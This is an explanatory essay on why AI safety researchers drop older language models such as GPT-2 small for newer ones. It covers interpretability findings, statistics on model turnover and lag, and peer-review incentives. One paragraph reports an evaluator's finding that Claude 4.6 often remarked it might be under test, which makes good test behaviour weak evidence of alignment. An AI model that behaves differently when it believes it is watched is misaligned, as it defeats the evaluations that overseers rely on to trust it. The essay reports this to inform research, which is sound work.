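# Why AI safety researchers leave older models for newer ones, and what that says about diminishing returns

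## What it means to study a fixed model

AI safety research studies how artificial intelligence systems can fail or do harm, and how people can prevent that. Much of it consists of experiments on language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next and that now run chatbots and software agents. Companies release new models every few months and researchers tend to follow them, so work on any one model declines some years after its release. Researchers may have learned most of what they can about the model by then, or they may simply have moved on to newer ones. Which of these is true affects how much safety knowledge researchers could gain during a development freeze, a halt to the training of more capable models while research on existing ones continues.

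### Why a trained model stays the same

A language model is a neural network, made of many simple processing units arranged in connected layers. Each connection has a number, its weight, that sets how strongly one unit influences the next. The weights start out random, and during training an algorithm repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the model's mistakes (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). The first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A second stage refines the model, for instance by rewarding outputs that people prefer. The developers end up with a very large file of numbers that nobody chose one by one. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers almost never understand the mechanisms that training has produced. Researchers study trained models to work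 out what those mechanisms are.

A model's weights normally don't change after training. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out that praising a chatbot's answer has no effect on them. The chatbot's apparent memory of earlier conversations is text that the surrounding software keeps in a separate database. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, developers usually train a model, freeze it, evaluate it and deploy it, and people then use the frozen version for months.

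*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) describes one exception, an open model with 27 billion parameters (the learned numbers, nearly all of them weights) that received its own graded answers and edited its weights in response. Its accuracy on problems it had not seen rose by 6.6 points. But an edit like that produces a second model, and anyone who kept a copy of the original file can go back to it.

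Whether a model stays fixed depends largely on who holds its weights. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, keep them and inspect them. The owner of a closed model lets outsiders send in text and read the replies, and can change or withdraw the model at will. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) cites measurements in which the behaviour of two closed models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, drifted within three months; archived open weights will run indefinitely. A researcher can therefore give an open-weight model a sentence from an experiment of four years ago and get the same internal numbers, apart from rounding differences. They can also switch off one component, see what stops working, and switch it on again, which biologists can rarely do with a brain.

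GPT-2 small is the fixed model that interpretability researchers know best. OpenAI released it in February 2019 as the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters. Worried about misuse, the company held back the larger versions and released them in stages, ending with the weights of the 1.5-billion-parameter version. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads, which are components that move information from earlier words in a text to the current one. It was not trained as an assistant and only continues the text it receives. It is tiny by 2026 standards and runs on an ordinary laptop.

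### What a finding looks like

Interpretability is research that explains a model's behaviour by what happens inside it. Sharkey and colleagues describe the most ambitious kind as reverse engineering. Researchers break the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test it. If the test fails, they try different parts or a different hypothesis.

The best-known worked example is a study of GPT-2 small by Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They took sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which an English speaker would finish with "Mary". Over 100,000 sentences of this type, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The question was how. Their answer involves 26 attention heads, most of which carry out a simple procedure:

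1. Some heads detect that one name (John) has occurred twice.
2. Other heads use that signal to steer later heads away from the repeated name.
3. The later heads copy the name that remains (Mary) to the output.

Components like these and the connections between them form a circuit, the small part of a model that researchers hold responsible for one behaviour. To find it, Wang and colleagues started at the output and worked backwards. They ran the model on the original sentence, but replaced the signal from one head to a later component with the signal that head produced on a sentence with three unrelated names. If the preference for "Mary" dropped sharply, that pathway mattered. To check the whole circuit, they "knocked out" the attention heads outside it by replacing their outputs with average values, then measured whether the rest of the model could still do the task.

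It mostly could, but the explanation has gaps, which the paper reports. When the researchers knocked out the heads that copy the name, other heads that had been doing little took over, so it is hard to tell when anyone has found all the relevant parts. The circuit failed the hardest of their tests for completeness. They also left aside the feed-forward layers, the model's other main kind of component, even though knocking out all but the first of these layers destroyed the model's ability to do the task. This standard example of an explained behaviour therefore only partly explains one grammatical pattern in one small model.

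Circuits of attention heads are only one way to carve up a network. The obvious alternative is to look at single units, and it works badly, because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. The sparse autoencoder is a tool for getting around this. It is an auxiliary network that researchers train on recordings of a model's internal activity. In GPT-2 small, that activity at a given layer and word is a list of 768 numbers, x. The autoencoder turns x into a much longer list, f, and then tries to rebuild x from it:

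f = ReLU(Ax + b), x′ = Bf + c

A, B, b and c are learned numbers, and ReLU sets every negative value to zero. In the basic version, training minimises the error ‖x − x′‖² plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the entries of f. The error term keeps the reconstruction accurate, and the penalty pushes most entries of f to zero, so that only a few "features" are active for any one word. A researcher then reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly and tries to name it. The name is often sensible, but Sharkey and colleagues count it as an open problem that these methods have no solid theory behind them, so there is no guarantee that the features are the units the model computes with.

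*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) gives examples of such labels, using a related method that takes apart the weights. It examined how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "The siege lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. The study ranked 9,208 of the model's internal units by their contribution to this behaviour, and a much newer model, GPT-5.5, summarised the passages that activated the top ones. Two of the three highest-ranking units in layer 10 were labelled "numeric/year", and one in layer 8 was labelled "quantity". The third unit in layer 10 was labelled "species/name", which has no evident connection with comparing years, and one in layer 6 was labelled "mixed lexical", which suggests that its passages had no clear pattern.

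Alignment researchers, by contrast, study whether a model behaves as people intend and how developers can bring that about. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines alignment as a model's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, an agenda with more than 100 contributors, observes that current work emphasises behaviour. It also reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested Anthropic's Claude 4.6 and found that the model's text very often mentioned that it might be in a test. Good behaviour under those conditions may reveal little about behaviour in ordinary use, and Apollo concluded that its evaluations could not provide reliable evidence of alignment.

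No amount of work on GPT-2 small would have produced that result, since the model can't reason about its situation. Some of the move to newer models is scientifically justified, because the behaviour that worries people doesn't exist in the old ones. The case for moving is much weaker in research on, say, how a network represents grammar.

### Two senses of "new"

A finding is new if nobody knew it before, even if other researchers had already examined the model. People who discuss this research often confuse the newness of the finding with the newness of the object of study. When Wang and colleagues published their circuit, GPT-2 small was already three years old, but the finding was new.

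The same is true of work from late 2026, when the model was more than seven years old. *Beyond Patching* (2026) examined how GPT-2 small works out what a pronoun refers to and found no dedicated circuit. The model appears to use heads that serve other tasks, such as making verbs agree with their subjects. *What Survives Distillation?* (2026) compared GPT-2 with DistilGPT-2, a smaller model trained to imitate it. DistilGPT-2 still wrote fluent text, but the circuit for the Mary-and-John sentences was completely gone. Although both models were old, the finding is useful to anyone who compresses models today because it shows that fluent output is poor evidence that the original's mechanisms have survived.

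Studying a new model can also lead to a familiar finding. A team could search for the Mary-and-John circuit in a model that came out last month and find the same design as before. This would largely confirm the earlier finding, which is useful because it shows that the result holds in more than one model.

The distinction matters because journals, employers and funders can reward either new findings or new objects of study. If they reward new findings, researchers can earn the reward without abandoning an old model. If they reward new objects, which is a novelty incentive, researchers will move to newer models even where an old one would answer their question better. A relevance incentive rewards studying the models that companies now build or deploy. It also pushes researchers toward newer models, but it is better justified, as the Apollo example shows.

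### Whose choices are at issue

Three groups do most of this research: university researchers, independent researchers and small non-profits, and the staff of AI laboratories (the companies that build the leading models). They often work together. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* has authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, MIT, Tel Aviv University, and small organisations such as EleutherAI and FAR AI. Researchers also move between groups. Arthur Conmy worked on the Mary-and-John circuit at Redwood Research, a non-profit, and is listed under Google DeepMind in the later *Open Problems* paper.

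Their incentives still differ. A doctoral student needs papers that reviewers will accept. An independent researcher may depend on short grants and hope for a job at a laboratory. A laboratory scientist can look inside models that outsiders can't, and has an employer with a strong interest in the current product. Trišović notes that well-resourced laboratories can absorb the repeated work of switching models and rechecking everything, while poorer institutions struggle with it. Members of all three groups might drop the same model in the same year for different reasons.

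### What a falling number of papers could mean

Trišović searched more than 108,000 papers that cite one of 62 language models and picked out the roughly 22,500 that use the model as a tool, for example to classify documents. In those papers, use of a typical model rises after its release, peaks and then declines. This curve is only indirect evidence about researchers who study the models themselves. The study also doesn't establish why use declines, though displacement by better models would fit the data.

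Displacement by a better model largely explains a fall in research output on a model that researchers use as a tool. They have little reason to keep an old classifier once a better one is available. But if researchers are trying to understand the model itself, a fall in output doesn't show whether they had finished understanding it, and there are three possible explanations.

The number of new findings about a fixed model can decline for three reasons. The first is exhaustion, when little discoverable knowledge is left and each further year of a researcher's work turns up less. The second is abandonment, when researchers leave even though the work is as productive as ever. For example, if ten researchers produce twenty findings a year and eight of them leave, the remaining two might produce four. The total has then fallen by 80%, but the yield, the number of findings per researcher-year,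 is still two. The third is a method limit, when researchers have found what present tools can reveal but much remains unknown.

The effect of a freeze depends on why researchers left the older models. If there was little left to find, researchers who returned to them would gain little. If researchers left while there was still more to find, those who returned could expect to pick up about where their predecessors left off, and more people would mean more findings. If the available methods had reached their limit, extra people would achieve little until somebody built better tools, and then the old models could suddenly become productive again.

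The 2026 work on GPT-2 small shows that researchers had not exhausted what they could learn from that model. We can't conclude much more from it, because nobody has published a count of the researcher-years behind it. But *Beyond Patching* and *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* each applied a new method to the old model, which suggests that earlier research may have been limited partly by its tools.

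## How quickly researchers move from one model to the next

Trišović reports that scientists took up and dropped the language models of 2023 much faster than those of 2019. Other studies find that most papers still use models well behind the best available at the time. A field can change models quickly and still always be a year or two behind. But nearly all of this evidence concerns models that researchers use as tools or test on practical tasks. There is much less evidence on how long interpretability researchers keep using a model.

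### Measuring the rise and fall of a model

A paper can cite a model without using it. For example, a paper on medical chatbots might mention GPT-4 in its introduction but run every experiment on another model. Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* that citation counts over five years overstated real use by 160%, so 100 uses would be counted as 260.

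To count real uses, Trišović had GPT-4.1-mini read each sentence citing one of the 62 models, along with the neighbouring sentences, and classify it as a background mention, use of the unmodified model, or use after further training. A paper counted as using a model only if the model helped produce its results, so polishing the prose with a chatbot didn't qualify. About a fifth of the citing papers had used the model they cited.

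Trišović then defined two measures. Let u(t) be the number of papers that use a model t years after its release.

- **Time to peak** is the age t* at which u(t) is highest.
- **Lifespan** is the length of the unbroken period around t* in which u(t) stays at or above half its highest value, u(t*)/2.

Suppose 40 papers use a model in its first year, then 100, 200, 120 and 60 in the following years. Its use peaks in the third year and stays at or above half the peak from the second year to the fourth. Both measures compare a model only with its own best year. This makes niche and popular models comparable, but it also gives a model with 20 users as much weight as one with 2,000.

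Yearly counts are noisy, so Trišović fitted a smooth curve, a parabola, to the counts for each model and read the two measures off the curve. If the counts are scaled so that the highest value is 1, the parabola is

u(t) = 1 − a(t − t*)²

where a larger a means a sharper rise and fall. Use drops to half its peak when a(t − t*)² = 0.5, which happens √(0.5/a) years before the peak and again √(0.5/a) years after it. The lifespan is therefore 2√(0.5/a) years.

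Trišović also fitted one curve to all the models from each release year. The table gives each curve's peak and value of a. The last two columns are calculated from these values and are approximate, partly because a curve averaged over many models may not reach exactly 1.

| Release year | Models | Peak (years after release) | a | Years above half of peak | Approximate date of peak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
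| 2019 | 13 | 4.0 | 0.06 | 5.8 | start of 2023 |
| 2020 | 6 | 3.4 | 0.08 | 5.0 | mid-2023 |
| 2021 | 6 | 2.9 | 0.15 | 3.7 | late 2023 |
| 2022 | 14 | 2.0 | 0.26 | 2.8 | start of 2024 |
| 2023 | 19 | 1.5 | 0.45 | 2.1 | mid-2024 |

A separate calculation used the individual curves of the 57 models whose use had clearly peaked. Each later release year was associated with a 27% shorter time to peak and a 23% shorter lifespan. At that rate, if a model peaks 4 years after release, models released one and two years later would peak after about 2.9 and 2.1 years.

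The trend can't continue at this pace for long. If the time to peak kept falling 27% a year from 4.0 years for the 2019 models, a 2026 model would peak about five months after release, before most journals could publish a paper that used it.

### How much of the speed-up is real

Trišović's data end in 2025, so a model from 2023 has just three yearly counts and can only show an early peak. If its use were going to peak in 2028, the method would class it as still rising and drop it from the calculation. A 2019 model has seven yearly counts, so it can show a late peak. The sample of recent models therefore over-represents those that peaked early.

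This probably doesn't explain most of the result, because Trišović found only three models still rising, and only one of those came from 2023. Of the 21 models from that year, 19 had peaked and declined. Trišović also repeated the calculation without the youngest models. Time to peak fell by 23.5% a year for models released from 2019 to 2022 and by 17.9% a year for those released from 2019 to 2021, compared with 27% in the original calculation.

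Trišović argues that if the effect were only an artefact, it would have shrunk towards zero in this test. That seems right, but the effect did shrink by a third, from 27% to 18%. Some of the original 27% may come from the short record of the newest models, or the change may really have been faster in 2022 and 2023, so 18% is the more cautious figure.

The last column of the table shows that the models' peaks all fall within about 18 months, between the start of 2023 and the middle of 2024, even though their releases span four years. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and many other chat models followed. If many researchers switched to those models at about the same time, the older models would have peaked at a greater age than the newer ones, even if the pace of switching had not been steadily rising. The data fit a single large switch, a steadily rising pace, or some of each. Models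 from 2024 and later should help distinguish these explanations once they have a long enough record.

Gaps in the database could produce a similar pattern. Both Trišović studies rely on Semantic Scholar, a large index of scientific papers, and Trišović and colleagues warn that it adds papers late. When they wrote, it held fewer papers from 2024 than from 2023. The later study used a copy from February 2026 and left out that year's papers. But if many papers from 2025 were also missing, every model would appear to decline in 2025, and the newest models would appear to decline at the youngest age.

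In a check against sentences that people had labelled, the classifier caught only 57.6% of those that described a real use. But if it misses the same share every year, the shape of the curve doesn't change. Real counts of 100, 200 and 100 would become roughly 58, 115 and 58, so the peak year and the lifespan would stay the same.

The misses would distort the result only if they became more or less common as a model aged. Trišović suspects that authors stop citing a model once it is a standard part of their software. That would make old models look shorter-lived than they were, so the true speed-up would be larger than measured.

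Other checks barely changed the result. Trišović tried cut-offs for lifespan between 30% and 70% of peak use, instead of half, and the annual decline stayed between 22% and 23%. Counting each family of related models only once gave declines of 27% in time to peak and 21% in lifespan. Adjusting for model size made the fall in time to peak slightly steeper, at 30%. We can be fairly confident that scientists moved through the models of 2022 and 2023 faster than through those of 2019, though the exact rate is uncertain, as is whether the speed-up has continued.

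Some models remain widely used even after a decline. In 2025, six years after release, the largest version of GPT-2 still had 78% as many users as in its peak year, and RoBERTa, a text-analysis model of the same age, had 79%. They were exceptions, since only nine of about 25 models from before 2022 still had more than half their peak number of users.

A model's release year predicted its lifespan far better than its size or design did. Trišović found no sign that open weights prolong a model's life, but 53 of the 55 models in that comparison were open, so the data could hardly have shown an effect. Open weights might still prolong use, since nobody can withdraw them.

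### Most papers still trail the newest models

Although scientists drop models quickly, the models they use are typically at least three years old when their papers appear. Trišović and colleagues found this by linking 1,629 models to about 522,000 papers that cite them. The average age was 3.3 years in linguistics and chemistry, 5.8 in materials science and 6.0 in physics.

The models were also small. About two-fifths of those that scientists adopted in 2024 had fewer than 100 million parameters, which is fewer than GPT-2 small has. That year, the average new model was 6.9 times as large as the average model in scientific use. In 2015, by contrast, the average model in scientific use was 5.4 times as large as the average new one.

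These figures cover more than language models. Image models made up 62% of all use, and a physicist who sorts detector images with an old, reliable network may have no reason to replace it. The overall lag is therefore weak evidence of how language researchers behave, although the average was still 3.3 years in linguistics, where language models dominate.

In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) looked at papers that test language models on practical work in medicine, law, coding, education and other fields. They measured how far the tested models were behind the best available model in capability instead of years. They used the Epoch AI Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one number and is scaled so that GPT-5 scores 150. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 142.0 and Claude Opus 4.5 scores 149.9. In the 12,668 papers they could score, the best model in the median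 paper was 10.45 points behind the best model available at the time of the test. The gap grew by about 4 points a year.

The size of that gap depends heavily on a guess about dates. Few papers state when the researchers ran their tests, so Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that the other tests took place 180 days before publication. If they took place on the day of publication, the median gap would be 14.84 points, and if they took place a year earlier, it would be 3.83. In the 746 papers that gave a date and could be scored, the gap was 3.52 points, though researchers careful enough to report the date may not be typical. The gap was positive and growing under every assumption they tried, but 10.45 points is only a rough estimate of its size.

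A smaller audit suggests that the age of the models in a study is related to how the study is published. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) examined 40 studies that appeared between July 2025 and July 2026 and calculated the age of the newest model in each. The median was 395 days for the 25 journal articles and 56 days for the 14 preprints, which authors post online without waiting for peer review. Iacono chose the studies for variety, so these medians can't be generalized to other research. Some preprints also used older models. The newest models in three preprints that appeared on the same day in July 2026 were between 455 and 722 days old.

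*The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) concludes that randomised trials lag behind new models because of which models researchers choose, not because journals are slow or rigorous research takes time. Among the medical papers that named a model, the median randomised trial evaluated one released 21 months earlier, compared with 3 months for the median preprint. But among papers on model families that were still receiving updates, trials were no further behind than other studies. The overall difference arose because 62% of trials had evaluated a discontinued family, compared with 16% of preprints.

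Their evidence doesn't fully support this, because slow research could still account for much of the gap. If a team began a trial of GPT-3.5 when it was current and published two years later, after the family was discontinued, the trial would count as a poor choice of model even though the problem was delay. Their method of dating models also hides delay. When a paper named a family such as GPT-4, they assumed the trial used the newest version on sale at publication, which keeps the measured lag short for any family with regular updates. Only 22 trials had evaluated a family that was still in development.

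### Why faster turnover hasn't closed the gap

Turnover is how quickly researchers take up and drop a model after its release, while lag is how old the models are in the papers published at a given time. Turnover can be quick even when lag persists. Suppose a company releases one model every January, and ten papers use each model in its first year, twenty in its second, ten in its third and none after that. Turnover is quick, since use of each model peaks about a year and a half after release and ends within three years. Yet in any given year, thirty of the forty papers use a model that isn't the newest, and the average age of the models used, across all forty papers, stays at a year and a half.

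In Gringras and Salahshoor's data, GPT-3.5 Turbo was the most common main model in every quarter of 2023. GPT-4 led from the start of 2024 until the third quarter of 2025, and GPT-4o led after that. Three models therefore led in a little over three years. But GPT-4, released in March 2023, was two and a half years old by the end of its lead, and GPT-4o was well over a year old when it took over.

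The capability gap can also widen while the lag in years stays the same. If papers trail the best models by one year and those models improve by 10 index points a year, the gap is 10 points. If progress speeds up to 15 points a year, the gap grows to 15, even though researchers choose models exactly as before. The gap's growth of 4 points a year is therefore weak evidence that researchers have become slower to switch.

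The medical study by Bin Tareaf and colleagues separates these effects more carefully. They measured lag as the time from the release of the newest model family a paper names, in its latest version, to the paper's publication. The average rose from 1.33 quarters (about four months) at the start of 2023 to 6.08 quarters (about eighteen months) in the spring of 2026. They point out that it would have risen somewhat even if researchers had changed nothing. When papers keep using a discontinued model, their lag grows as the model ages.

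They therefore asked how fast the lag would have grown if researchers had kept the mix of model families they used in 2023. The answer was 0.753 quarters per quarter, which would have brought the average lag to 10.92 quarters by 2026. The actual growth was 0.329. The share of the ageing that researchers offset by moving to newer models is

1 − 0.329/0.753 ≈ 0.56

or 56%. Researchers did move, then, but only a little more than half as fast as they would have needed to in order to keep the lag constant. They also spread out. The most popular family's share of all mentions fell from 72% to 25%, while the number of families that papers named in a quarter rose from 5 to 37.

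Starting in early 2023 somewhat exaggerates the rise in the lag. ChatGPT was only a few months old then, so papers about it had to have a short lag. The lag was bound to grow somewhat once researchers had older chat models to keep using.

Over a long enough period, faster turnover should make papers more current. This is hard to see partly because Trišović gives every model equal weight, while the lag studies count papers. If a field had ten new models that peak after a year, with 20 papers each, and one five-year-old model with 1,000 papers, the typical model would have a short life, but most papers would use the old one. A few models that stay popular can therefore keep a field's papers out of date even while researchers quickly move on from dozens of others.

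### Models that researchers study for their own sake

None of these studies measures how long researchers keep trying to understand a model. Researchers doing that work have less reason to stop when a better model comes out than people who need a tool do. Trišović's counts may well include some interpretability papers, since running experiments on a model is a way of using it, but the published totals don't separate them out.

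Nobody seems to have counted which models interpretability papers study each year across the whole field. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field at length, but organises it by method and research aim, not by model. Without such a count, nobody can say how fast interpretability researchers as a group leave a model, or whether they have sped up, as users of tools have.

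The nearest thing to a count of researchers' moves between models covers only one topic, grammar. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviews 337 papers, published up to July 2025, on how well language models handle syntax. Some of these papers test only a model's output, while others look inside it.

BERT, a model that Google released in 2018, accounted for 30% of the more than 3,000 results in the review, or 58% together with its variants. It reads a whole sentence at once instead of predicting the next word, and for several years it was the standard tool for analysing text. *Which \*BERT?* (2020) had already warned, "We are overinvesting in BERT."

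The number of papers on syntax peaked in 2022, about four years after BERT's release, and most of the results came from BERT and its close relatives. Trišović found that models from 2019 also took four years to peak, so researchers on this topic may have stayed with older models no longer than users of tools did at the time. The comparison is rough, because the review counted papers on all models together. Trišović's 62 models also don't include BERT, because the study left out the 2018 releases, which were too few.

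Graichen and colleagues counted 27 probing studies of BERT-type models in 2022 and only 11 in 2023. This drop is more informative, because a new model may not have been the main cause. Many of the BERT studies used probing, in which researchers train a small program to read some property, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, from a model's internal activity. If the program succeeds, the activity contains that information, but this doesn't show that the model uses it. The computer scientist Yonatan Belinkov described this weakness in an influential critique in 2022.

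The review suggests that probing's share of the papers may have dropped because researchers became more aware of the method's limits. The timing fits, but the drop also coincided with the arrival of ChatGPT, which drew researchers towards models that predict the next word. Such models dominated the later papers in the review. Probing was the only approach whose share clearly shrank, while tests of output and other studies of internal mechanisms held up, which favours the first explanation.

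If that explanation is right, many researchers left BERT because they no longer trusted their main tool, rather than because they had learned all they could. Only 19% of the studies in the review intervened on a model to check whether it uses the information researchers found inside it. When the number of papers began to fall, researchers had not yet done this check for most of the findings about grammar in BERT and its successors.

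## How journals, conferences and reviewers reward newer models

Researchers may also choose newer models because papers about them are easier to publish. In machine learning, publishing mostly means getting a paper into one of a few large conferences, which count for more in computer science than journals do. Other researchers review each submission, score it and list its weaknesses. ICLR, one of the largest conferences, accepted only about 31% of submissions in 2024 and 32% in 2025, according to *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2025). Because most submissions are rejected, authors try to avoid weaknesses that reviewers can easily spot, such as the use of an old model.

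The main conferences don't officially require new models, and the evidence that reviewers penalise old ones is mostly indirect. But the way peer review works gives authors good reason to worry that they will be penalised for using an old model.

### How an old model becomes a liability

A hypothetical team starts an interpretability project in March 2025 and can study either GPT-2 small or an open-weight model released that month. GPT-2 small is easier to study because it runs on a laptop and the team can build on published circuits. The team chooses it and submits a paper to ICLR by the 24 September deadline.

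The reviews arrive on 11 November, and one reviewer asks whether the result holds in a newer or larger model. The team has until 3 December to respond. Three weeks may be enough to rerun a benchmark, but in interpretability, testing a second model can mean repeating most of the work. Attention heads don't correspond one-to-one across models, so the team would have to search for the circuit from scratch. If they used a sparse autoencoder, they would also have to find or train one for the new model.

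Authors' replies to reviewers can strongly affect whether a paper is accepted. Kargaran and colleagues found that ICLR 2025 accepted 56% of papers whose average score rose after the reviewers' discussion with the authors, and 8% of those whose score stayed the same. The first group started with higher scores (5.2 against 4.3 on average, on a scale up to 10), which explains part of the difference. But scores also tended to rise when authors supported their replies with evidence, and to stay the same when they defended themselves vaguely. A team that can run an extra experiment in time probably has an advantage.

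Suppose the team can't, and instead withdraws the paper and resubmits it to ICML, another large conference, by 28 January 2026. The new reviews are due on 12 March, a year after the project began. Companies have released several more models by then, and the new reviewers may ask about those. If the team added a second model over the winter, that model may already look dated too.

If the team had started with the newer model, that model would have been about eight months old at the first review and a year old at the second. Reviewers could still have asked for a more recent one, but they would have had less reason to. They could also have asked for a check on an older model, which would have taken a similar amount of analysis but much less computing power.

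Authors may plan around such requests even if few reviewers make them. Most ICLR papers in 2024 and 2025 had four reviews. If each reviewer had, say, a 15% chance of objecting to the model's age, independently of the others, the chance of at least one objection would be

1 − 0.85⁴ ≈ 0.48

or nearly even. A team that expects this can start with a newer model, and then the reviewers have nothing to object to. This makes the effect hard to measure, because the reviews would contain few complaints about old models even if fear of those complaints had driven researchers away from them. Authors may also overestimate the risk and avoid old models needlessly.

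Two years before ChatGPT, Rogers and Augenstein (2020) complained in *What Can We Do to Improve Peer Review in NLP?* that reviewers wanted comparisons with the latest state-of-the-art model, which left experiments out of date by the time authors submitted them. (NLP, natural-language processing, is the branch of computer science that deals with human language.) Their complaint applies most directly to papers that propose a better system. It applies less to a paper on how GPT-2 small keeps track of names, because such a paper doesn't claim to outperform other models.

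Another of Rogers and Augenstein's ideas fits interpretability better. Because it is hard to judge how good a paper is, they suspect that reviewers unconsciously answer an easier question, such as whether they can see an obvious way to improve it. Adding a newer model is an obvious improvement to almost any paper, and a reviewer can suggest it without understanding the rest. Rogers and Augenstein thought this would explain why conferences accept a smaller share of short papers, which have less room for experiments. One conference in 2020 accepted 16.7% of short papers and 24.6% of long ones. But short papers may also be weaker on average, and Rogers and Augenstein relied largely on their own experience and on earlier studies of peer review.

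Rogers and Augenstein argued that fashionable topics are easier to publish, and pointed to more than 150 studies of BERT in about two years. The fashionable model isn't always the newest, though, as BERT stayed popular for years. They also believe that reviewers are more comfortable with work that has clear predecessors, which could help a paper on a standard test case such as GPT-2 small.

### Requests for more experiments

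There is better evidence that reviewers ask for experiments without good reason. Purkayastha, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LazyReview: A Dataset for Uncovering Lazy Thinking in NLP Peer Reviews*, studied criticism that relies on a rule of thumb instead of a close look at the paper. They used 684 reviews of 476 papers from 2022, taken from ACL Rolling Review, which handles reviewing for the main NLP conferences. GPT-4 searched the reviewers' lists of weaknesses and picked out 1,776 passages that might be this kind of criticism. Two doctoral students sorted 500 of these into categories, a more senior researcher settled their disagreements, and a language model trained on such examples sorted the rest.

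In the 500 passages that people sorted, the most common kind of lazy criticism was a request for extra experiments without proper justification. Complaints about a lack of novelty and about language errors came next.

These results don't measure how often reviewers ask for newer models, because the category covers unjustified requests for experiments of any kind. The reviews also date from a time when few reviewers could have asked for a comparison with a chatbot. The sorting was somewhat subjective too. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the two students' agreement was 0.31 at first and 0.52 after the team clarified the categories and added examples. The machine's labels are even less reliable, since in tests the model chose the same category as the experts only 46% to 59% of the time.

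ACL Rolling Review now discourages such requests. It notes in its guidelines that a reviewer can always think of another experiment, and that a paper needs only enough evidence for its own claims. Reviewers should list anything more as a suggestion, not a reason to reject. Under a newer entry, they should ask for a comparison with a closed model such as ChatGPT only if it bears directly on the paper's claim, partly because outsiders know too little about these models for the comparison to mean much. ACL Rolling Review attributes many such requests to an assumption that "scientific questions can only be asked of the 'best' models". The entry doesn't cover newer open-weight models, so the general advice applies to them.

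ICLR lets reviewers ask for new experiments if they are limited in scope and help to validate results already in the paper. Reviewers could disagree about whether adding a second model qualifies. It is a small addition if researchers can reuse their code, but nearly as much work as a second paper if they have to find a new circuit.

Reviewers are sometimes right to ask for another model. If a paper claims to explain how language models keep track of names but studies only GPT-2 small, a reviewer should object. ACL Rolling Review lists this as a genuine flaw, and one of its examples is a paper that draws conclusions about language models in general from models of one size. The concern is well founded, since even DistilGPT-2 lacks GPT-2's Mary-and-John circuit.

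If a reviewer wants to know whether a finding is general, another model of the same age, with a different design or different training data, could be as good a test as the newest model. A current model is essential only if the authors make claims about the systems people use now. Authors can also narrow their claim, for instance by putting "GPT-2 small" in the title. The *Acceptance Criteria* of the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) explicitly allow this as an alternative to more experiments. At a conference that also scores significance, though, a narrower claim may lower the paper's score.

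ACL Rolling Review also discourages reviewers who have seen an earlier version of a paper from raising new issues when it is resubmitted. Authors need to compare their work only with closely related research published at least three months before their original deadline. These rules help teams that resubmit within the same system, but not those that move from ICLR to ICML. ICLR similarly excuses authors from comparing their work with papers published in the two months before its deadline. Both comparison rules apply to published research, and neither limits how new a model reviewers can ask for.

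It is unclear how much difference the guidelines make. ACL Rolling Review adopted its list of lazy criticisms in 2021, but Purkayastha and colleagues note that such criticisms still accounted for 24.3% of the problems that authors reported with their reviews at a major conference in 2023. Disappointed authors have a motive to complain, so the true rate of lazy criticism may be lower.

Purkayastha and colleagues also had doctoral students rewrite 50 reviews in a small experiment. One pair had only the guidelines, while another also saw which passages were lazy and why. Judges found the second pair's reviews more constructive in 70% of comparisons and the first pair's in 25%. Reviewers may therefore respond better to specific corrections than to general guidelines. Since October 2024, authors have been able to report specific faults to the person who oversees the reviews of their paper.

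### What counts as original

Kargaran and colleagues found that complaints about novelty were closely linked to low scores. They had GPT-4o label the strengths and weaknesses in reviews of 4,000 ICLR papers, then built a statistical model to predict the scores from these labels and the length of the comments. Criticism of a paper's novelty or contribution had the largest weight, at 0.47, followed by criticism of its experiments, at 0.32.

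These figures don't prove that a lack of novelty lowers scores, since a reviewer who dislikes a paper for other reasons may look for faults. Adding the labels also improved the model's predictions only a little, from 0.43 with comment length alone to 0.49, on a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1.

The novelty complaints were mostly about overlap with earlier work, lack of originality or lack of a clear contribution. None of these is about the model's age, but they are probably more likely when the model is old, because researchers have already published so much about it. If a team finds a tenth circuit in GPT-2 small, reviewers can compare it with the previous nine. Had the team used the same method on a model released last month, there might have been no earlier circuit to compare it with, and the paper could have looked more original even if it found the same mechanism. Demand for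 new findings can therefore become an incentive to study newer models.

The conferences themselves define originality more broadly. In their 2026 guidelines, ICML and NeurIPS, the other very large machine-learning conference, both tell reviewers that an original paper doesn't need an entirely new method and that new insights from evaluating existing methods are equally valuable. A real discovery about GPT-2 small should easily meet this standard.

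A paper whose only lesson is about an older model, such as GPT-2 small, is more likely to struggle on significance, which ICML scores separately. NeurIPS reviewers consider whether other people are likely to use the results or build on them, and ICML reviewers consider whether the problem is important or relevant. A reviewer can reasonably mark the paper down on these criteria, so the official scoring rewards relevance.

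NeurIPS also has a category for negative results, which might suit a team that failed to confirm an earlier claim about an old model. But the result has to contradict a popular belief and change how researchers think about an important question. A refutation of the Mary-and-John circuit might qualify because that circuit is well known, but a failure to confirm an obscure one probably wouldn't.

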